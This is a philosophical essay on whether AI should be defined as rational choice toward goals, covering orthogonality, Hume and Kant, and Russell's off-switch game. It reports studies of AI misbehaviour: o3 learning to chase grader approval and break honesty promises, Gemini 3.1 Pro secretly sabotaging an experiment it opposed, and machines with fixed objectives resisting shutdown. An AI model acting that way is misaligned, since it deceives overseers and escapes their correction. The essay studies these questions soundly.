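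This is probably the best evidence so far that training can give a language model something like a goal. It also answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, since the experiment only has to distinguish two candidates. But it covers only coding and a few related tasks in one training run, and Højmark and colleagues don't claim that a model seeks reward everywhere. The test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Still, the result counts against Sutton's view that models merely imitate people, at least once reinforcement learning has begun. It also calls for caution in defining AI, because a system may choose very well in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to give it.

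### Tasks that take people 27 hours

In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

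Whether a long task shows that a system has a goal depends on how much can go wrong along the way. A spreadsheet can do in a second the sums that would take a clerk a week, but nobody thinks it has a goal. In a long software task, a program may fail to install, a test may reveal a mistake made hours earlier, or the first plan may turn out to be hopeless. A fixed series of commands would soon fail. An agent that keeps finding other ways to the same result passes the test of the chair in the robot's path many times over, and assuming it has a goal is by far the easiest way to predict what it will do next.

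So success at such tasks is good evidence that a system has a goal in Dennett's sense, at least while the task lasts. This is consistent with scattered failures, since a model can fail in a different way each time at tasks beyond its ability and still work steadily through the ones it completes. But success doesn't show which goal the agent has. An agent whose goal is working software and one whose goal is a high score will finish the same task whenever the grader is accurate. Success also doesn't show that any of the goal remains after the user ends the session.

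On this evidence, Sutton is mostly right about a model that has only learned to continue text, but wrong about the same model once it has been trained on outcomes and is run as a coding agent. The rational-choice definition easily covers the coding agent. It is much less clear how to apply it to a very capable system that has no goal.

### A scientist that wants nothing

Some researchers want to build such a system. MacDermott and colleagues note that both Dennett and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called for AI that is explicitly not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a design called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. If a doctor asked how likely a drug is to cure a patient, the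 system might answer 30% without trying to get the drug prescribed, cure the patient or prompt another question. The paper also suggests using the system as a guardrail, to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

Suppose a machine with no goal of its own explained diseases better than any living scientist. Hardly anyone would deny that it was artificial intelligence. The definition is therefore too narrow if it requires a system to have its own goal, since it would exclude this machine while including a robot that finds its way around furniture by bumping into it.

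Scientist AI can be defended as meeting Russell and Norvig's definition of intelligence, which requires a performance measure but not a goal inside the machine. A judge can score its answers for accuracy, just as a judge scores the two-square vacuum cleaner, which contains no representation of a clean floor. But this defence gives up the idea that intelligence consists in pursuing goals, and the goal then belongs to whoever does the scoring. A weaker defence is that giving an answer is an action and accuracy is the goal. This repeats Patel's first reply to Sutton and has the same weakness, because the system does nothing to make its answers come true or its questions easier. The argument would also apply to linear regression, which likewise gives the most accurate answer it can.

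It is also uncertain how long such a system would stay without goals. A user could ask it which of a thousand possible actions would be most likely to make a company rich, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat this the next day. Planning needs only a world model and a goal, and Scientist AI would supply an excellent world model. The combination would be an agent, just as a language model becomes one when a program executes its output. Bengio and colleagues' machine would be unchanged, and the goal would have come from the user.

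## Judging the purpose that a system optimises

Someone who calls an AI system "good" may mean that it is skilled at reaching its goal, that its goal matches what people meant it to do, or that they use it for a good purpose. A machine that only answers questions can be excellent at doing so even if its user has an evil plan. The rational-choice definition covers only skill. But some philosophers think that a fully rational agent would also have good goals, and if they are right, a definition based on rationality requires more than it appears to.

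### One route planner, two cargoes

Suppose a route planner's goal is to get a van across a city in as few minutes as possible. The bridge takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 on the tenth, when traffic blocks it, so it averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes. The ring road always takes 26, so the planner sends the van over the bridge.

A hospital could use the planner to send insulin to a clinic, and a terrorist could use it to send a bomb to the same street. The cargo doesn't appear in the calculation, so the planner would make the same choice for both and get the same score on any test of skill. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) observes that one drone can deliver "a pizza or a bomb", and attributes the difference to the drone's goal. But if the drone's only goal is to reach an address, the difference lies in the purpose of whoever loaded it.

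A skilled system can also have a goal that misses what people meant. The hospital wants usable insulin, and travel time is only a rough proxy for that. If the road to the bridge is full of potholes and the vials break, the planner has still found the quickest route, and the hospital's purpose is still good. If the potholes shake the bomb's detonator loose, the quickest route fails the terrorist's purpose in the same way, which is good for everyone else. A close match between goal and purpose is therefore desirable only when the purpose is good.

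*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two ways in which language-model agents go wrong. In *harmful compliance*, a model does what its user asks, but the request is harmful. In *agentic misalignment*, it pursues some motivation of its own against the user's instructions. Fixing only agentic misalignment would make an assistant more reliable for terrorists as well as hospitals. EU law can accommodate both problems because it distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose.

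### Hume, Bertrand Russell and Simon on ends

Skill and purpose come apart in a route planner, but they might come together in a system that could reason about anything, including whether to carry bombs. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reasoning alone could never have this effect. His argument runs roughly as follows, with "passion" covering every kind of desire and emotion:

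1. Reasoning discovers either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or causes and effects.
2. Mathematics moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes.
3. Knowledge of causes and effects moves people only if they already care about the causes or the effects.
4. So reasoning alone never gives anyone a motive.
5. Only a contrary motive can oppose a passion, so reasoning alone can't oppose one either.

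Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false or conflict with the truth, any more than being thirsty or more than five feet tall can. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't work. For example, a person who longs for a fruit will stop wanting it on learning that it tastes foul. But a person who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" need not have made any mistake.

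On this view, evidence that the bridge is shut or the street is empty might change the terrorist's plan. But if the terrorist simply wants people dead, no evidence or calculation could show that the wish is an error.

A critic can object to the first step of the argument, because Hume's list may leave out a further kind of reasoning, about what is worth doing. Most ordinary cases do fit Hume's account, though. If we keep asking the merchant why he wants the total, we eventually reach something he just cares about.

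Hume was still willing to condemn a bad purpose, though he didn't think that having one was a failure of reasoning. He wrote that actions make a person criminal only as proofs of "criminal passions or principles in the mind".

Two centuries later the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), quoted and fully endorsed Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions. Reason, he wrote, is the choice of the right means to an end and has "nothing whatever to do" with choosing ends. If he wants to fly to New York, it is reasonable to board the plane going there rather than the one to Constantinople, but reason didn't give him the wish to go. He held that there is "no such thing as an irrational aim", except one that is impossible to achieve. He did not always think this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* calls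 the book his "Humean wobble".

Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the General Problem Solver, brought the same idea into AI. In *Reason in Human Affairs*, he describes reason as "wholly instrumental" and says it "cannot tell us where to go", only, at best, how to get there (quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). His view is slightly milder than Bertrand Russell's, because he thinks reason can tell us little rather than nothing about ends.

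*What's Special about Humeanism* calls Hume's theory the one to beat and says that some form of it seems to underlie decision theory and much of social science. Even *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a dissertation that attacks the view, admits that it is natural to reach it. It is hard to see what could support a decision to act except a goal the person already has.

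According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, Aristotle thought full rationality meant using practical wisdom to select the end as well as deliberating about the means. His view therefore fits the General Problem Solver poorly, although Russell and Norvig trace the program's method to his remark that doctors deliberate only about how to heal. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, explains that "cleverness" in translations of Aristotle means effectiveness in pursuing ends that are in fact bad. The terrorist's route planning would be clever in this sense, but not wise.

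### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to machines. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

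The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the literal thesis is false for reasons like these. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe, for example, would be too complex.

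Bostrom's main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, much as the route planner can plan for any cargo. He thinks Hume's theory supports the thesis by blocking the objection that great intelligence brings certain beliefs, which then produce good motives. But he doesn't rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Engineers might also build something so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires.

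Armstrong starts with AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that pursues whatever reward signal its designer connects to it. AIXI can't be built, so he imagines giving an AIXI-like agent some goal *G* and asking it to design a machine that could run in the real world and pursue *G*. If it succeeds, a real machine with that goal is possible. The thought experiment doesn't prove that the designer would succeed, but anyone who thinks a real machine couldn't have some goals has to believe that every designer would fail to build one, including a human society that spent a million years and vast resources on the project.

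His argument about *oracles* is harder to rebut. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. Like Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, it becomes part of an agent once another machine acts on its answers. If that machine has goal *G*, the two form a superintelligent agent with goal *G*. An opponent has to hold either that nobody could build an oracle or that every oracle would mislead people who asked it for help with a bad plan.

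Armstrong also considers what would have to happen for all superintelligent machines to end up with the same morality. Designers with immoral aims would want to prevent this, because a machine that changed its goals would be useless to them. Every one of them would have to fail, even if they knew about the danger and planned against it for years.

### What the definition settles and what training decides

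Part of the orthogonality thesis is true by definition. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. This definition doesn't mention which ends an agent has, so no end can count against the agent's intelligence. Similarly, we can replace the utility function in the formula for expected utility without changing the rest of the calculation. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is "trivially true" of a machine whose programmers give it a separate utility function.

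He therefore tries to show that it also holds for designs such as neural networks, where nobody can simply swap the goal. He suggests, for example, pairing an intelligent system that values its own survival above everything else with a simple monitor. The monitor measures progress towards *G* and threatens to erase the intelligent system if progress stops. The pair would pursue *G* with all the intelligent system's ability, much as a person held at gunpoint will fill in forms carefully.

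The orthogonality thesis does not show what goals real systems will have. Language models learn their skills and much of their behaviour from the same human writing, so in practice ability might tend to come with decent conduct, or with cunning. Only studies of trained systems can establish whether it does. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, some writers defend the modest claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one about what AI will be like, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

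Armstrong thinks that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. That warning is enough to matter for the definition of AI. If a machine can choose excellently for a terrible goal, we learn nothing about whether to want it from the fact that it is intelligent in Russell and Norvig's sense.

### Kant, Gewirth and Korsgaard

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant deny that reason only serves desires. *Against All Reason?* (Finlay, 2023) describes them as holding that "ought" expresses a command of reason that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. They think reasons are general. If a terrorist's cause justifies using strangers as a means to it, then anyone else's cause would justify using the terrorist in the same way, which no terrorist could consistently accept.

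Alan Gewirth tried to prove this idea in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong cites as the basis of one argument that AI would behave morally. Gewirth argued that an agent with any purpose needs freedom and some minimum of well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so consistency requires it to respect everyone's freedom and well-being, whatever its own goal is.

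The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A machine that makes paperclips needs electricity and may carefully protect its supply without supposing that anyone ought to provide it. If it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others. A Kantian may reply that such a machine doesn't really act for reasons and only moves efficiently towards a result. That may well be true, but moving efficiently towards a result is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

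Christine Korsgaard's more basic objection is that instrumental reason cannot stand alone. Hume's followers usually accept that people ought to take the means to their ends, so they would call a terrorist who refuses to put fuel in the van irrational. But wanting something is only a fact about a person, and it is unclear how that fact could create an obligation to buy fuel. If the end gives the terrorist a reason to take the means, there must first be some reason to pursue the end. So anyone who believes in reasons about means must also believe in reasons about ends.

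*Practical Nihilism* replies that someone persuaded by Korsgaard's argument that instrumental reasons require reasons for ends could either accept both or reject both, concluding that there are no reasons for action at all. Korsgaard assumes that nobody could live with the second conclusion, but her argument is incomplete until someone rules it out. Finlay examines the same response, which is to doubt that reason requires even taking the means to one's ends.

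Another reply is that instrumental rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and refusing to take the necessary means. The terrorist can avoid this combination by fuelling the van or by giving up the bombing. This reply removes the oddity, which Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental*, that people with wicked ends would otherwise seem obliged to carry them out. It also means that instrumental rationality does not favour giving up the bombing over fuelling the van.

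Engineers can build a route planner without settling any of this, because the planner only has to take the bridge, whether or not it is obliged to. Korsgaard's argument is a stronger objection to the wording of the textbook definition. Russell and Norvig say that a rational agent does the "right thing", but if Korsgaard is correct, there is nothing right about choosing the best means to an end that nobody has any reason to pursue.

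### Parfit's Future Tuesdays

Hume and Bertrand Russell would both be wrong if an aim could be irrational without resting on a false belief. Derek Parfit, in an example Bostrom quotes, describes a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt and that he will mind it as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. His indifference doesn't rest on a factual mistake, yet it seems hard to deny that something is wrong with his reasons.

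Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's imagined man is irrational, but argues that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, because he could still predict and plan impeccably. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but it separates intelligence from rationality, which the textbook definition joins. If Parfit is right that the man is irrational, "rational choice" is too strong a term for what Russell and Norvig describe.

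Bostrom may also slightly overrate the man's planning. On Monday, the man will pay to exchange a mild filling on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday he will pay to change it back, and on Wednesday he will pay to move it to the following Tuesday. Unless he foresees this and stops himself, his dentist can keep charging him for changes indefinitely. So even someone who agrees with Hume can criticise the man, because his preferences on one day defeat his preferences on another. That criticism doesn't apply to a terrorist who consistently wants the same deaths.

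### Moral facts that motivate

A superintelligent machine would presumably discover truths in physics that people have missed. If there are moral truths, it should discover them too. Understanding them might be enough to change what it does, since we doubt that someone who calls torture wrong but feels no reluctance to commit it really understands the word "wrong". This suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good because of its intelligence.

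*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) separates three claims in this argument. The first, *moral realism*, is that an objectively true morality exists. The second, a form of *moral cognitivism*, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn that morality. The third, a form of *moral internalism*, is that any such agent that knows this morality will act on it. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström calls the combination a "Tall Order". He doubts that all three are true but accepts that most of his own case for orthogonality would fail if they were.

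That case depends on how a machine would compare goals. Suppose a paperclip maker considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. An exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker changed its goal. Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which his opponents deny.

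Bostrom has an answer that doesn't assume this. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be superb at planning. The internalist claim is also weaker than it first appears, because people often do what they believe to be wrong. Other desires must therefore be able to outweigh any motive that comes with moral knowledge, and a machine could have such desires too.

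A machine that obeyed the moral truth would not necessarily be safe either. Häggström points out that if pleasure were the only thing of value, such a machine would have reason to replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity changes the meaning of "intelligence" between its two premises. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They argue that this premise concerns *general intelligence*, the ability to do everything people can do with their minds, but better, including reflecting on goals and changing them. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.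 Müller and Cannon accept this thesis only for *instrumental intelligence*, which takes the goal as fixed.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Writers who warn of AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than Go. But a machine that thinks of banks and off-switches can already reason about things outside the game, and Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it couldn't also reason about whether winning matters. An adult playing against a child can notice that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

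Häggström replies that the machine could consider every one of these thoughts without accepting them all. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false for this machine that keeping promises is better than breaking them when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that sparing humanity is better and still not care. Häggström can't think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he uses the instrumental meaning of "intelligence" in both premises.

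His reply repairs the logic of the argument, since a machine that is very good at achieving its goals in the world could be dangerous whether or not it reflects on them. His account of reflection is less convincing. He suggests that people revise their goals largely because they are confused about what they want, and that an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin is one of the closest human equivalents to a single-minded machine. Most people would say that an addict who thought about his life and stopped had used his intelligence, not lost some of it.

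Müller and Cannon also cite a gap in decision theory. It has well-developed rules for changing probabilities in response to evidence, but writers on the subject have almost entirely neglected the possibility of changing utilities, although the mathematics allows it. The textbook definition inherits this gap, because it judges an agent's choices by a measure that the agent has no part in revising.

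### Sabotage and ethical training in language models

Existing AI models can be capable enough to do research work without being honest. In one simulation, Lynch and colleagues gave each of twelve models the job of research agent at an AI company whose team was about to run an experiment that the agent had opposed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs, for example by replacing data that the experiment needed with zeros. Kimi K2.6 made a secret change in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, though they sometimes interfered openly.

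Most of the models never interfered in secret, but that doesn't show that intelligence leads to goodness. Developers also train their models to be honest, presumably with varying effort and success, and these figures can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of training. Nor do they rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it out on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sabotage is also mainly evidence that a system isn't doing what people told it to do, and its purpose may not be bad. Gemini, for example, had objected that the experiment would take away a model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. A model could also help the terrorist from start to finish without sabotaging anything.

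Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), instead trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. A Kantian might find this encouraging, since practice in moral reasoning seems to have improved conduct in quite different situations. But the researchers chose what kind of advice to teach. Testing whether the reasoning itself improved the conduct would require training a model as intensively to give callous advice and seeing whether it resisted.

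Neither result could settle the philosophical question. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so even if every model tested were honest, an equally capable dishonest one might still be possible. Dishonest models would not refute the Kantian claim that a perfectly rational agent would be good, because no existing model is perfectly rational.

### Efficiency, results and blame

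Bertrand Russell came close to treating efficiency as valuable whatever the end. He argued that people can oppose reason only if they think it good for others to choose means that can't achieve the ends they profess, and he found no morally respectable grounds for thinking so. A terrorist driving a van to an attack is an obvious counterexample, because everyone else in the city has good moral grounds for hoping that he takes a bridge that doesn't lead to his target.

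Efficiency seems to magnify whatever value the purpose has. Saving a van ten minutes is good if it is taking insulin to a clinic and bad if it is taking a bomb to a crowded street. Kant thought that a cool head makes a scoundrel worse as well as more dangerous. Skill in a bad cause can still do some good, because a careless bomber may kill more people than a careful one, and a shorter route uses less fuel whatever the van carries. But the value in these cases lies in the lives and fuel saved, and it would be just as great if luck had saved them.

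A good result does not excuse a bad purpose. Suppose a terrorist plants a bomb and the police clear the street. The detonator fails, and a firefighter checking an empty clinic finds a gas leak that would have killed dozens of people. The terrorist has saved lives, but hardly anyone would think better of the terrorist. For Hume, this is because an action counts against a person as evidence of their motives, and the terrorist's motives were murderous. Someone who judges actions only by their results would be glad that the terrorist tried, but could still want the terrorist in prison, because people who plant bombs usually kill.

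The same reasoning applies to rational choice, which we judge by what the agent could expect rather than by what happened. By that standard, the terrorist's choice was dreadful because the likely result was a massacre.

Good purposes excuse bad results more often, though not always. Levine describes a pizza drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Hume observed that people do not blame someone for harm done "ignorantly and casually", whatever the consequences. That seems right for an owner who could not have known the map was wrong, but it is much less persuasive for a manufacturer that sold thousands of drones without checking their maps, because the manufacturer could have foreseen that some would be wrong.

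Hume also thought that people direct their anger only at creatures with "thought and consciousness", so he would not have blamed the drone. With simple machines, that leaves only the people who built or used them to blame. Blame is harder to assign when a system acquires a goal that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's o3 seems to have done when it learned to seek its grader's approval. The developers and users of such a system may all have had good purposes. If it does harm, whether anyone is at fault depends largely on what the developers could have learned by testing it first.

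## Deciding whether the definition should require a good purpose

Better testing would prevent some of the unintended harm from AI systems. But Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces part of the problem to the definition of AI that he and Norvig did much to spread. Under what he calls the *standard model*, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He thinks this model "is a mistake", despite its achievements.

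### Objectives that people misstate

Russell accepts that we can judge a person's intelligence by how well their actions are likely to serve their objectives. He thinks it was a mistake to apply the same standard to machines, because their objectives come from people rather than from themselves, and people can rarely say completely and correctly what they want. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, with catastrophic results.

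The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. If a vacuum cleaner scores points for the dirt it picks up, only a fairly capable one will find the strategy of dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

In lecture slides from 2020, Russell applies the argument to social media. A program whose objective is to maximize clicks can learn what people want, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. It is plausible that such a program might do this, but showing that it has happened is harder because it requires separating the program's influence from everything else that changes people's minds.

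The problem is better documented in a language model. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score stands in for what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues studied a training run of OpenAI's o3 and found that further training made the model more responsive to that score and more likely to break a promise of honesty when keeping it would have lowered the score.

Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives instead. Teaching slides from UC Davis present his two standards, under which a machine's intelligence depends on how well its actions are likely to serve its own objectives, and its benefit to people depends on how well those actions are likely to serve theirs. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook makes the same change. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, quote its statement about machines that "we want them to pursue our objectives".

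### The off-switch game

A machine can't look up people's objectives, so Russell and his colleagues use a model called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, but at first only the person knows what earns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind the model: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

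*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

Suppose a cleaning robot finds some beads under the bed. There is a 0.6 chance that they are rubbish, in which case removing them is worth 10 to the owner. Otherwise they come from a necklace she has been looking for, and removing them is worth −10. The robot can remove the beads at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her stop it.

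| What the robot does | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Removes the beads at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets a faultless owner decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, because she will stop it only when its plan is bad for her. Its objective is to get the best result for her, so it gains nothing by disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the robot believes about the value of acting, as long as the person always chooses correctly. If the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad for her, letting her decide is strictly better than acting without asking or switching itself off.

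Real owners make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whatever the beads are, then letting her decide is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This falls to 2 at *e* = 0.4, so above that rate the robot does better to act at once. The limit equals the robot's chance of being wrong about the beads. If it were 90% sure that they were rubbish, acting would be worth 8 and asking would be worth 9 − 10*e*, so it should ask only if the owner errs less than one time in ten. A robot that is certain has no reason to ask anyone who ever makes a mistake. This can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch.

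The owner's answer matters because it is evidence of what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, *e* would be 0.5 and asking would be worth only 1. Engineers can't make a robot safe just by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it would ask about every crumb. The calculation assumes that asking has no drawbacks. If each question reduced the payoff by more than 4, perhaps because the owner was asleep, the robot should go ahead without asking.

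### When a machine would not defer

The owner in this example knows everything relevant about the beads. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the person and the machine each know something that the other doesn't. An assistant has a program for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which of the two the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

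| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | 5 |

Running a program has an average payoff of 2 on the new system and −1 on the old one, so if the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only when she has the new system. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can raise it to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.75 by running programs for the old system without asking and asking only about programs for the new one. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best assistant sometimes acts without permission.

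If the assistant could tell the user which program it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or the machine less, sometimes make the best assistant defer less often. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out two further gaps in the original argument. A machine might not value learning, and one that does might still not learn what people prefer.

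These results show that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee obedience, but not that a fixed objective would be better. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses assistance games to criticise a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate individual answers and the developers reinforce the highly rated ones. This discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because its rating depends on a single reply. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the user wants, so the model gains by asking and not by deceiving. The drawback is that developers need a model of how people will respond to the assistant, which is difficult to build.

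### Rational choice for other people's ends

The robot with the beads still makes a rational choice in the textbook sense. It takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived, but it averages over both what might happen and what the owner might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their approach a "useful generalization of the classical AI paradigm of rational agents". Russell describes the standard model as an extreme special case of the new one, suitable only where people can state the objective in full, as in a game. His revision therefore changes whose utilities the machine maximises but keeps the rest of the definition.

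Making a machine uncertain about what its user wants narrows the gap between its goal and the user's purpose, but doesn't prevent that purpose from being bad. A route planner that was uncertain where a terrorist wanted to go would ask him, then plan the route. Making the planner more intelligent wouldn't help either if almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).

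One reply is that "our objectives" includes the objectives of the people in the street. According to Sparks and Wright, Russell does not want "loyal" machines that serve one person at the expense of others. Counting everyone would rule out the bombing, since the victims have far more to lose than the terrorist has to gain. But counting everyone requires a way to compare different people's preferences. Russell lists this among the open research problems, along with what to do about the preferences of evil people. Sparks and Wright add that whole societies may prefer bad ends. Slavery, for example, would still be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, thought it was permissible.

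People's objectives also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, and warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If we judged such a machine only by their final preferences, it would look like a great success. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects to treating AI mainly as an optimiser of ends that people already have. Some choices are irrevocable and transform the person who makes them, and Ji wants to judge AI partly by whether it protects people's ability to become capable of such choices. Emigration might be an example, since someone deciding whether to emigrate may not yet have the preferences that will matter most in ten years.

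### Requiring the machine to have good ends

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) think Russell should have gone further. They want machines to reason about which ends are worth pursuing. They argue that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however well it satisfies human preferences.

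In their other paper, Sparks and Wright develop a version of this view from Aristotle. They read his remark that doctors deliberate only about means as a claim about what good deliberation involves. A geometer who wants to draw a square inside a circle can't use just any method, because the result has to be a proper construction. If no proper construction exists, she can't find the steps. They argue that, in the same way, nobody can deliberate well about how to achieve a bad end. On this reading, Aristotle does not support the textbook definition.

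As a definition of intelligence, this is hard to accept. If a machine designed a nerve gas that no chemist had thought of, people would be frightened because it was so intelligent. Wright and Sparks are more convincing when they treat reasoning about ends as an ability that a machine might lack. But a machine could have that ability and still serve bad ends. It might explain why burglary is wrong and then help the burglar, just as people often do what they believe is wrong. Requiring the ability would therefore not ensure a good purpose, and requiring good conduct would add something other than intelligence to the definition.

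Another risk is paternalism. Sparks and Wright imagine Ebenezer, who neglects his friends and every other interest to make money, and consistently prefers to live that way. A machine that decided his true objective was a balanced life would be making a decision that most people think is his to make. Sparks and Wright admit this difficulty but distinguish interpreting his objectives from helping him achieve them. Ebenezer may have the final say on what he wants without being entitled to unlimited help. The distinction also works well for the terrorist, since a machine can understand perfectly what he wants and refuse to provide it.

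### Values in the word "intelligence"

Some critics think a neutral definition is impossible. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also mix description with evaluation. Defining AGI by economically valuable work implies that other work matters less, and leaving out physical tasks ranks the mind above the body.

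They also criticise what they call the *instrumentality thesis*, the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has, and cite Russell's account of the standard model as an example. They argue that adopting this view encourages developers to build machines that can optimise for their designers' goals but can't question them. A different definition could count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence, so the choice of definition would affect what kind of machine developers build.

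Some researchers try to avoid the problem by offering a definition only as a common language for comparing systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that deciding what the comparison is for still involves values. For example, "Levels of AGI" is meant to help measure progress and assess risks, but the best scale for one may not be the best for the other. Choosing a scale for risk also means deciding which risks matter most.

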